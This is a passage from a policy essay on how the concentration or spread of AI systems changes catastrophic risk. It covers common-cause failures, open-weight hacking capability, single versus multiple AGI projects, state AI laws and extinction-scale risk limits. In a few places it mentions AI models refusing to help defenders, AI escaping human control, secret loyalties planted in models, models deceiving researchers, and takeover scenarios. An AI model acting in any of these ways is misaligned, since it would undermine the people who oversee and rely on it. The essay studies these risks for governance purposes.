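Defenders of diffuse AI can reply that shared failures are a design problem, which operators could solve by using different models, suppliers and safeguards. In the example of 1,000 systems with a beta factor of 0.1, if half the operators switched to a second model that was equally reliable and had unrelated flaws, the largest shared failure would fall from 1,000 deaths to 500, and the mean square from 1,090 to about 600. With ten such models, the mean square would be about 207.

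The gain depends on the second model being nearly as good as the first. If it fails twice as often, expected deaths rise from 10 to 15 a year, while the mean square of deaths falls only to about 960. Someone who squares deaths would count the switch as a 12% improvement, despite the five additional expected deaths a year. Anyone who uses a much lower exponent would want every operator to keep the better model, even with its shared flaw.

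Chen found a similar trade-off within a single system. When three models answered by majority vote, they scored on average 10 percentage points lower than the best of the three on a harder test and 2 points lower on an easier one, because weaker models outvoted the strong one. When the models were of similar quality, a mixed group scored higher than repeated answers from the best model, but only by about 2.7 points.

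Operators also need to know which models really differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a way to judge this from the text that models produce. They took responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by storing two models' responses together. The saving is greater when the texts share more patterns. They then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 is the maximum.

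The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different 0.086. Comparing the meaning of the responses didn't help, since the averages were 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. A buyer can therefore reduce shared errors by choosing models carefully, but even the most different pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance. The study observed existing models, so it can't show that making a model more different would make its errors more independent.

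Using one AI system to check another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A human check or a physical limit, such as a maximum dose built into an infusion pump, is less likely to fail for the same reasons as the model. But human checks are slow and expensive, and many tasks have no equivalent of a maximum dose.

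Some sharing is also hard to remove because separate systems can't work together without it. Singh and colleagues compare their decentralized AI to the internet, where anyone can take part by following agreed standards. A flaw in such a standard could affect every participant, even if their models were very different.

### Whether markets supply it

An operator who switches to a less reliable model bears the extra failures, while other people get most of the benefit of a smaller worst case. Markets tend to provide too little of anything that burdens the provider and mostly benefits others. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that formalizes the problem. In their model, a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent evaluators who make more random errors.

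Kim and colleagues' results suggest that if buyers all look for the most accurate models, they will tend to end up with models that make the same mistakes, even when they buy from different companies. But more accurate models also fail less often, which may matter more. If each system's chance of failure falls from 1% to 0.1% a year while the beta factor rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the yearly chance that they all fail together halves, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. A rising correlation between models therefore doesn't prove that large shared failures are becoming more likely.

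Markets do supply some diversity for other reasons. Chen describes companies that spread their work across hundreds of models from dozens of providers, choosing among them by cost, speed and reliability. Companies increasingly do this through a routing service, which sends each request to one of the models. The router then becomes a shared component, and an operator that reaches all its models through one router still has a single point of failure. Chen reached all 67 models in the study through one such service, OpenRouter.

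Staggering updates is a cheaper protection than buying several models, and CrowdStrike promised to do this after its 2024 outage. If a flawed update goes first to 10 of the 1,000 systems and the flaw shows up immediately, the other 990 are safe. Staggering adds little expense and mainly delays the update, so suppliers may adopt it without being forced to. It doesn't protect against a flaw that stays hidden until a rare event triggers it everywhere.

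Dealing with hidden flaws requires knowing which AI systems share parts, and no single operator can see that. A regulator could require hospitals, banks and power companies to report the model, cloud provider and monitoring tools behind each important AI system, along with every failure. Nuclear analysts can estimate common-cause failures only because a central database records which components failed together and why. Analysts could not estimate a beta factor for AI from a list of accidents that left out the shared parts, however many accidents it contained.

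## Which arrangement allows the largest accidents

Different models, separate suppliers and staggered updates make it less likely that many AI systems fail together, but they don't limit the harm from a single system that can kill 100,000 people by itself. If an AI model could guide someone through making a dangerous virus, the size of any resulting epidemic would depend on the virus and the response to it, not on whether other people used similar models.

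Both the size of the largest possible accident and the frequency of accidents near that size matter, and the arrangement that is worse on one can be better on the other. Centralized AI may allow a larger accident because nobody outside the project could stop it, while diffuse AI may have large accidents more often because more people could cause one.

### One system that nobody can check

A flaw in the only advanced AI system affects everyone who depends on it, and no comparable system exists to reveal the flaw or limit the damage. Suppose a developer's tests and a rival's scrutiny would each miss a dangerous flaw one time in ten. If the two are independent, both would miss it one time in 100, compared with one time in ten for the developer's tests alone.

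People could also capture the system deliberately. In Forethought's analysis of a single Western project, Davidson and Hadshar worry about secret loyalties, which are hidden biases that make an AI system serve its developers or some other small group. Engineers at rival projects would have the skill and motive to expose such a bias, but a single project would face few outsiders like them. It also wouldn't need to sell its best model to keep up with competitors, so its leaders could keep that model for themselves.

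Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes the extreme case. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly led to far more capable systems, the first project to build AGI might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would in effect be a world government, and a single error or betrayal inside it could harm everyone alive. Forethought calls this scenario speculative, and it depends on very fast, sustained progress that the project can achieve without outside help. If bottlenecks slow progress and competitors catch up within months, the largest accident is much smaller.

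Centralization makes it easier to stop if researchers find signs that a model is deceiving them. A single project can pause to investigate without losing ground to a domestic rival, and a government has only one organization to persuade. But this advantage depends on the people in charge wanting to stop.

### Many holders of the same capability

The case against diffuse AI starts from simple probability. Suppose n independent holders each have a chance p per year of causing a very large accident, by misuse or by mistake. Each holder avoids one with probability 1 − p, so all of them avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one large accident in the year is therefore

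1 − (1 − p)^n

If 100 holders each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident that year is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. The table gives the yearly chance for other numbers.

| Holders | 1 in 1,000 each | 1 in 10,000 each | 1 in 1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
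| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Practically certain | 63% | 1.0% |

When the chance of at least one large accident is small, it is close to n × p, so doubling the number of holders roughly doubles it. If the holders are not independent, the chance can be anywhere from p to n × p. It is p if a shared cause makes all the holders have accidents at once, but many large accidents then happen together.

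In the invented comparison from earlier, centralized AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 100,000 people, and diffuse AI had only small accidents. Now suppose 100 of the diffuse operators each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an accident that large. Diffuse AI would then have large accidents about ten times as often as centralized AI, in addition to its small ones. It would be worse under any severity exponent, and someone who especially dislikes large accidents would have an extra reason to prefer centralized AI. Ten such operators would be enough to match centralized AI's risk of a large accident.

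### Why the chance per holder changes

The formula treats p as fixed, but p can depend on the number of holders. If two developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of a catastrophe, the total is 0.2%. If three more join and the resulting race leads all five to cut their safety testing, each might have a 0.3% chance. The total would then be about 1.5%, with racing contributing slightly more to the increase than the extra developers. Competition could also reduce the risk. If the five competed on safety and cut p to 0.03%, the total would be 0.15%, lower than with two developers.

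Another example comes from one of the critics who replied to Davidson and Hadshar. Suppose a hacker has a 50% chance of stealing a project's weights when there is only one project. With three projects, the hacker has to divide their effort, and the chance falls to 33% for each. The chance of stealing at least one set of weights is then 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance for each would have to fall to about 21%. The critic made up these percentages, but they show how far p has to fall before dispersal reduces the overall chance of a theft.

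Holders also differ in risk, and the riskiest ones contribute most of the total. If nine careful laboratories each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe and one careless laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the careless one accounts for about 92% of the risk. Excluding it would reduce the risk far more than halving the number of careful ones.

Containment is the most important way p could fall. Other holders of advanced AI might detect an attack, patch the systems it targets or produce a treatment before it becomes a catastrophe. Davidson and Hadshar's side of the debate argues that a dangerous AI system is less worrying among powerful, trustworthy ones than alone. If nobody could contain an accident at a single project, n equally risky holders are as safe as one only if they contain all but one in n of each other's accidents. Three holders would have to contain two out of three accidents,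 and 100 holders would have to contain 99 out of 100.

That might be realistic for attacks on software, which defenders can patch, but much less so for a contagious virus, because people die while others develop and distribute a vaccine. The critic thinks attackers have the advantage in general, since people are easy to kill and a small group could use threats to extort power from governments. If that is right, a good AI system that arrives three months before a dangerous one wouldn't help much.

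### How quickly the number of holders grows

Few organizations can train a leading model, but many can run one once somebody publishes comparable weights. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from January 1 to May 28, they took the open-weight model with the highest score on a combined index of benchmarks, found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, and averaged the gaps between the two dates. The average rose to six months if they required the open-weight model to score strictly higher.

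Edwards and Emberson think they may have understated the gap, because open-weight models do worse on private tests and closed developers don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models?* also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. But more recent figures are in the same range. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, an advocate of open models, gives a gap of 4.4 months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

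A general index is a poor measure of the ability to cause mass harm, so tests of hacking are more relevant. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published such tests in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months.

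The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. AISI also warns that open-weight models may not match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. Later results suggest that the gap didn't keep shrinking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that lag for the newer GLM-5.3. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, another open-weight model, far behind the leading American models on offensive hacking. None of these tests covers biological weapons.

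The lag gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose only five developers can build a dangerous capability at first, but 1,000 groups can run it after an open release. If each holder has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the release raises the total yearly chance from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 100. Delaying the release by another four months avoids about a 1 in 300 chance of catastrophe. If defenders use the delay to halve each holder's chance, they also halve the risk in every later year.

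They need to lower p because nobody can lower n by recalling the weights. AISI notes that users can strip out the safeguards. The cost of running a model limits n somewhat, but the simulated attack cost only an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed model it matched.

Open weights can also help defenders. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, when hackers attacked the AI company Hugging Face, built-in restrictions stopped closed models from helping, and the company defended itself with an open-weight GLM model. A closed developer could fix this by giving verified defenders less restricted access, so the case is stronger evidence against poorly designed restrictions than for releasing every model.

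### One Western project or several

Davidson and Hadshar compare a single Western AI project with several on racing, security and concentrated power. A single project would have no Western rivals to race, which should leave more time for safety. They expect only a modest gain, because regulation could also slow down several competing projects and competition sometimes rewards the safer developer.

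Merging the US projects could ease or intensify the race with China. By pooling its computing power, the United States might gain a large enough lead to pause at a dangerous moment. But a national project might convince China to speed up, and it would be hard to pause if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would do more to keep model weights away from ordinary criminals than from China, which has more skill and would have a stronger motive to steal them. They also think the US government could protect several projects if it chose to.

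They still lean against a single project because it would concentrate power, but they are very unsure. They say that how well either arrangement is designed matters more than the number of projects. Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) is below 10%, which they say is lower than many other people's. Someone with a much higher estimate has more reason to limit the number of projects.

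The critic who worries about attackers compares each new project to drawing a ball from an urn that holds good and bad AI systems. Because one bad draw could be catastrophic, the critic wants the world to draw as rarely as possible and inspect each ball carefully. The critic doubts that regulation could make several projects safe enough, and says that regulation strict enough to do so would amount to centralization. Davidson and Hadshar's side replies that it reserves "centralized" for a single project that does all the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. They also argue that one responsible developer could make everyone safer by sharing a method for controlling AI or proving that the usual methods are dangerous. The critic responds that companies rarely give valuable secrets to competitors.

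Another critic objects to comparing the projects on the same date, because a merged project may have a more capable model by then, which is more tempting to steal. The critic says that if the models are equally capable, the temptation is the same and the merged project's better security makes theft less likely. The reply is that a national project would itself show China how important the technology is, which would increase the temptation even if the models were equally capable.

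In a later exchange, Davidson and Hadshar's side said two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each project adds a 0.2% yearly chance of a catastrophic accident, and the yearly chance of somebody seizing power through AI is 1% with one project, 0.3% with two and 0.2% with six. The combined yearly risk is then about 1.2% with one project, 0.7% with two and 1.4% with six. In this example, the second project removes most of the risk of a power seizure, and the next four add more accident risk than they remove in seizure risk.

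### An international project

Countries could instead share control of a single project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes one modeled on Intelsat, the international consortium that ran communications satellites. It would have nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions but not for major ones, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights. Members would agree not to run their own very large training projects without approval.

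Two features of the design address the lack of outside checks. Every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centers, and each would hold only part of the encrypted weights. Splitting the weights makes them harder to steal than giving every member a full copy. If nine countries each hold a full copy, and each copy independently has a one in ten chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least one is 61%. If each country instead holds one part, with the same chance of theft, and a thief needs any five parts, the chance of losing the weights falls to about 1 in 1,100. The project would still have to assemble the weights to run the model, and a thief could steal them then.

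The kill switches also create a risk. If each of the nine members had a 1% chance per year of using its switch by mistake or as a threat, the chance of at least one such shutdown a year would be almost 9%. That risk could be acceptable in the early years, when few people depend on the system, but it would be harder to accept once hospitals and power grids did.

Forethought tentatively favors this kind of project over a purely American project, a UN-led one or private development. Its main doubts are about bureaucracy, concentrated power and how unusual such a body would be. The author now finds the case weaker, because a sudden leap in AI ability seems less likely than before and ordinary commercial incentives seem more likely to make AI systems controllable.

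### Lost political freedom

An F-N curve records only deaths, so a takeover of a government that kills nobody does not appear on it, and one that kills 50 people looks the same as a train crash that kills 50.

To count the loss, a regulator would first have to define it. Deaths are easy to count, but political freedom can erode over years, with no single event whose frequency an analyst could estimate. The regulator would also have to record how many people lost their freedom and for how long, and decide how bad that is compared with a death.

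Suppose centralized AI brings a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a takeover that deprives 330 million people of political freedom for 20 years, which is 6.6 billion person-years. Suppose also that the regulator counts each of those years as equivalent to losing 1% of a year of life, or about four days, and assumes that the average death takes away 40 years of life. The takeover would then be as bad as 1.65 million deaths, and the risk of it would be equivalent to 1,650 expected deaths a year.

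In the earlier comparison, diffuse AI caused 1,000 expected deaths a year and centralized AI caused 100. If diffuse AI carries no risk of a takeover, counting political freedom this way makes it the better arrangement, even for someone who is neutral about accident size. But if a year without freedom is only as bad as losing 0.1% of a year of life, the risk of a takeover adds the equivalent of 165 expected deaths a year to centralized AI's total, and centralized AI remains better. The ranking changes at about 0.5%, or two days of life per year, so it depends on how much one values political freedom.

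Permanent loss is harder still to count. Davidson and Hadshar are particularly concerned about a dictatorship that never ends, which would leave fewer people free to experiment with different ways of living. The number of person-years has no obvious upper limit in that case, and the result depends on how much weight the regulator gives to people not yet born. A yearly frequency also fits poorly, because society can lose its freedom permanently only once, while accidents on an F-N curve can recur. A 1 in 1,000 chance per year adds up to about a 10% chance over a century.

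Forethought uses a cruder scale, the number of people a government represents. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies that number by 100 million. Moving from a coalition of hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only about ten. Forethought therefore thinks avoiding autocracy matters far more than including every country. But this conclusion depends on comparing ratios rather than the number of people added. The second move adds more than 7 billion people, and the first adds only 100 million.

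### Few developers and many deployers

Mixed arrangements are meant to keep the number of holders small without giving one organization all the power. They differ mainly in who holds the full weights and who can cut off a dangerous user's access.

| Arrangement | Who holds the full weights | Who can cut off a dangerous user |
|---|---|---|
| One project that also sells its AI | The project | The project |
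| One pre-training project, several licensed companies | The project and any company that receives a copy | The company, and the project if it keeps the weights |
| Several closed developers | Each developer, for its own model | That developer |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Nobody |

A participant in the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's analysis proposed the second arrangement. A single project would do all the pre-training and test the resulting models for catastrophic risks, and the law would ban it from doing anything else. More than five companies would adapt its models and sell access to them. Only the project could build a more powerful model in the West, so it would have no Western rival to race. It also could not charge the public monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. But the companies would all inherit any flaw in the shared model, which brings back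 the risk of common-cause failure.

The risk of theft also depends on whether the companies receive the weights. If the project and five companies each hold a copy, and each has a 2% chance per year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 11% per year. If the companies run the models only on the project's computers, the chance stays at 2%. But the project could then cut off any company it disliked, and much of the power that the arrangement was meant to spread would return to the project.

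Davidson and Hadshar mention other mixtures. Several developers could compete but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This would limit dangerous new models without creating a monopoly. A law could instead force the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. This would limit the leader's power, but each sale would give another developer the weights, so it suits models that can't cause mass harm.

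Restricting only the dangerous capabilities would be better still. Many organizations could hold models that write software or read X-rays, while only a few closely supervised organizations could hold models that can design viruses. Developers would have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the widely shared models, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its filters and refusals.

All of these designs depend on rules that a powerful developer would have reason to break. Davidson and Hadshar have seen no convincing plan for stopping a centralized project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. The rules would also have to cover foreign developers. The open-weight leader in December 2026 was Chinese, and if the recent lag continues, a licensing scheme limited to Western developers could keep a new capability in few hands for only about three to seven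 months.

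## Size-based limits in AI rules, and their extension to extinction

Three American states already include accident size in their AI laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to plan for "catastrophic risk", and New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same definition of the term. Each law sets a severity floor, a size of harm below which the definition does not apply. None of them uses an F-N curve or a criterion line.

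### More than 50 people or $1 billion

California counts a risk as catastrophic if an AI model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, commits a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

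The California law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* then replaced the act's text with a version that has the same floor as California's. The governor signed the new version on March 27, 2026, according to the timeline in AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

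The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same floor. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but developers don't have to publish safety frameworks or hire outside auditors until 2028.

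The floor determines which risks a developer must plan for. Most of the duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain incidents, and California can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they don't. But these laws set no maximum chance of a catastrophe, so a company doesn't break them merely because its estimate is high.

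Britain's Health and Safety Executive also chose 50 deaths for its guideline, but attached a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. The American floor has no frequency and therefore no slope, so a risk of 51 serious injuries and a risk of human extinction fall into the same category and bring the same duties.

Europe has no comparable number. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Koessler and colleagues point out that the act also requires developers to consider each risk's severity and probability. The act's code of practice, published in July 2025, leaves developers to define their own risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do. A "serious incident" under the act can be a single death. European regulators therefore have more freedom to act on small accidents, but the rules give them less guidance on how much weight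 to give an accident's size.

Developers have used much higher floors in their own policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. OpenAI used nearly the same figures to define "severe harm" in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 deaths, that is 40 times California's floor. Large developers can no longer rely on these higher floors alone, because California requires their frameworks to cover catastrophic risks as the state defines them.

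### How a floor treats small accidents

A severity floor is an abrupt form of scale aversion. The table shows four ways for 600 people to die in a year and how many of those deaths count if a regulator ignores accidents that kill 50 or fewer.

| Deaths per accident | Accidents per year | Total deaths | Deaths that count | Harm score with an exponent of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 0 | 6,000 |
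| 50 | 12 | 600 | 0 | 30,000 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 600 | 36,000 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 600 | 360,000 |

If 600 people die each year and the accidents grow from 50 deaths each to 60, the squared score rises by 20%, but the number of deaths that count jumps from 0 to 600. If there were a thousand times as many of the 10-death accidents, 600,000 people would die each year and none of those deaths would count.

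A floor can also make a wider spread of deaths look better, which is the opposite of scale aversion. For example, one accident might be certain to kill 60 people, while another has an even chance of killing 50 or 70. Both kill 60 on average, so a scale-averse person prefers the first. With the floor, however, the first counts as 60 deaths and the second as 35 on average, because the 50-death outcome counts as zero, so the second looks better. A regulator could avoid this by counting only the deaths beyond the first 50. Both accidents would then count as 10 on average, and a wider spread would never look better.

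In the hypothetical comparison of the two AI arrangements, a floor excludes every diffuse AI accident, because each kills only 10 people. It would still exclude them all if together they killed a million people a year. No severity exponent has this effect, since enough small accidents outweigh a large one at any exponent. State legislators weren't choosing between centralized and diffuse AI when they wrote the floor, but a regulator who used their definition to measure AI's total harm would favor diffuse AI without counting most of the deaths.

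### When several harms are one incident

How a law groups harms can matter as much as the floor it sets. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier version of the California bill with a floor of more than 100 people. That version counted the total harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the final law counts only harm from a single incident.

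Suppose a criminal group tells an AI agent to attack 12 hospitals over several months, and 10 patients die at each. Counted as one scheme, the 120 deaths would have exceeded the earlier floor. Under the final law, someone would have to argue that the 12 attacks were a single incident. An attack that kills 60 people at once would exceed the final floor but not the earlier one.

The California Legislature did not define the standalone term "incident", so it is unclear whether a court would treat a common-cause failure at 1,000 organizations as one incident or 1,000. The earlier wording might not have settled this either, because an accidental failure is not a scheme and may not be a course of conduct.

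The limits on computing power and revenue leave further gaps for diffuse AI. A hospital that runs a model but has never trained one is not a developer under these laws. A company with $400 million in revenue does not have to publish a safety framework, even if its model is as dangerous as a larger company's. California's legislators acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be needed.

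### Whether other laws cover the rest

Legislators can reply that a floor just leaves smaller accidents to other laws. Injured people can sue, carmakers answer to road safety regulators, and medical devices need approval. In both California and New York, the new duties add to those under other laws, so a company can't use the floor as an excuse for an accident that kills ten people. If officials enforcing an AI law have little time, it makes sense for them to concentrate on disasters that no existing agency is prepared for.

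The three laws also cover some harms below the floor. Developers must report any theft of a model's weights, or any loss of control over a model, that kills or injures even one person. California gives them 15 days from discovering the incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Over time, these reports could help analysts estimate how often larger accidents might happen.

The reply is weakest for many small accidents with the same cause. For example, an AI system might recommend a wrong dose in rare circumstances, and nurses might approve it. If three patients die in each of 40 hospitals in different states, each state's health regulator sees only a few of the 120 deaths. The AI laws probably wouldn't apply even if a court treated all 120 as one incident, because the model did not help with a weapon, act without human oversight or escape anyone's control.

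Existing law could still compensate each family, but people might not notice the pattern for a long time. None of the three AI laws makes an agency responsible for counting ordinary malfunctions across hospitals, banks and other users. Without such a count, nobody can check whether other laws keep the small harms under control.

### From capability thresholds to risk thresholds

The most detailed early proposal for numerical limits on AI risk came from Koessler and colleagues in 2024. They call these limits risk thresholds and recommend that companies use them mainly to decide where to set the capability thresholds that most developers already have. The amount of computing used in training is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger, so thresholds based on it suit only a first screening. As an example of a risk threshold, a regulator might tolerate an extra 1 in 10,000 chance per year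 of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. If analysts think that ten groups attempt such an attack each year, a model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. The company would then work out which capabilities could help attackers that much, and add safeguards before a model reached them.

Each approach can be used to check the other. Capability thresholds chosen without a risk estimate may be far stricter for hacking than for biology, even if both could kill the same number of people. Comparing the thresholds by expected harm would reveal the difference. Naming an acceptable level of risk in advance might also make companies less tempted to declare a risk acceptable after they have spent heavily on a model.

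Koessler and colleagues, who suggest F-N diagrams as one format, take their example of a limit that penalizes size from Dutch nuclear regulation. It allows an accident with 10 × N deaths a probability of at most 0.00001/N² a year. If we write the number of deaths as D, then N is D/10, and the limit becomes 0.001/D². This is the same line that the Netherlands used for chemical plants. (They describe the allowed probability as falling exponentially, but it falls with the square of the number of deaths, which is much slower.)

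They don't recommend that slope, or any other, for AI, but they advise leaving a larger margin of safety when the possible harm is more consequential and harder to reverse. This differs from penalizing accidents for their size, because even a small accident can do permanent damage, while a country can recover from some large ones.

A regulator would also have to decide which harms fall under the limit. Koessler and colleagues think a 12-month period would fit companies' planning, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a one-year limit could miss it. They also think the limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, since developers sell their services globally. For comparison, American nuclear regulators consider the population within 50 miles of a plant.

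*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published a year later by SaferAI, also does not specify a slope. Its preferred limit, probability multiplied by severity, is neutral about size. Where severity is hard to measure, the framework allows a limit on the probability of a specific scenario, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model helps somebody damage critical infrastructure. A single limit like this has no slope. A regulator could create one by setting separate limits for disasters of different sizes, but the framework gives no numbers for them.

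The framework would turn the limit into pairs of measurements. Each pair has a measure of a dangerous ability, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, and a measure of the safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests they block. When the ability reaches a certain level, the safeguards must reach a matching level. The SaferAI researchers found in 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set the overall limit that these pairs should be based on.

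### Why estimates of rare AI disasters are unreliable

All of these proposals need estimates that analysts can't yet make reliably. Koessler and colleagues consider this the main argument against risk thresholds. There have been few serious incidents to learn from, so analysts must rely on models and expert judgment. Researchers don't understand well how AI systems work or why they fail. Companies know the most about what their AI systems can do, while governments know more about potential attackers, so neither can produce a good estimate alone.

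A company also has a reason to want a low estimate if a high one would stop a release. One precaution is to have a different expert estimate each step toward a disaster, so that no single expert controls the result. For a biological attack, the steps could be having the idea, acquiring the material, growing enough of it, preparing it and releasing it.

Splitting the estimate makes it harder to manipulate but does not make it precise. If each of the five steps has a 1 in 10 chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, the whole attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and all five errors go the same way, the true chance could be as high as about 1 in 400 or as low as 1 in 24 million. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but experts who learned from the same reports may well make similar ones.

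For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them. A company that exceeded one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, instead of automatically canceling a release. That seems sensible while the estimates are this rough. Under this approach, though, changing a line's slope from 1 to 2 would have little effect on what companies do unless the notified regulator had the power to stop them.

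### Two criterion lines at 8 billion deaths

Regulators drew their lines for factories, tunnels and ports, and Flanders ends its line at 1,000 deaths. Mathematically, though, a line can be extended to the whole human population. For 8 billion deaths, the neutral line F = 0.01/N gives a limit of about 1.3 × 10^-12 a year, and the Dutch line F = 0.001/N² gives about 1.6 × 10^-23.

| | 0.01/N | 0.001/N² |
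|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerated frequency | 1 in 800 billion a year | 1 in 64 sextillion a year |
| Years without extinction needed to show compliance | 2.4 trillion | 190 sextillion |
| Excess if the real chance is 1 in 1 billion a year | 800 times | 64 trillion times |

The middle row uses a standard statistical rule. If an event has a constant frequency of f per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is about e^(−f × t), which falls to 5% when f × t equals 3. Showing with 95% confidence that the frequency is below a limit therefore requires an event-free record about three times as long as the average interval the limit requires, but no record can be longer than the age of the universe, about 14 billion years.

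Even the risk of extinction from natural causes would fail this test. Our species has survived for roughly 300,000 years, which shows only that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 100,000 a year. That upper bound is 8 million times the neutral limit. The true risk may be far lower, but our survival record can't establish that.

When accident records are short, engineers usually analyze how a system could fail. This doesn't work at such low frequencies, because the analysis is much more likely to be wrong than the accident is to happen. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about the safety of particle colliders. Suppose an analysis puts the risk of extinction at almost zero but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, and that the real risk is 1 in 1 million a year if it does. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1 billion a year, 800 times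 the neutral limit. To meet that limit, the analysts would have to be sure that their chance of a serious error was close to 1 in 1 million, which few people would claim about a long safety report.

A limit line can't rank options that all fail it, and here the size of the excess adds nothing beyond the probabilities. If one AI arrangement has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing extinction and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the second is ten times further above the limit under both lines. This is because both options involve the same number of deaths, so the anchor and the slope cancel out in the comparison.

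Analysts may be able to compare two probabilities even when they can't estimate either one. Suppose the chance that an advanced AI system tries to escape human control is somewhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000, and is the same under both arrangements. If one arrangement would stop 90% of such attempts and the other 50%, the second leaves five times as much risk, whatever the true chance is. But the chance of an attempt may differ between the arrangements. A race between developers, for example, could make escape attempts more likely as well as harder to stop.

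### Extinction as a different kind of loss

Some philosophers think extinction doesn't belong on the same scale as other disasters. In 1984 Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much larger than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and generations of their descendants might follow for a very long time, but the second war would prevent all of those later lives.

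Later surveys support Parfit's claim about what most people think. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber reported in 2019 that people in Britain and the United States generally didn't regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a disaster that left some survivors. More of them did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. This suggests that many had been thinking mainly of the immediate victims, rather than weighing the future and dismissing it.

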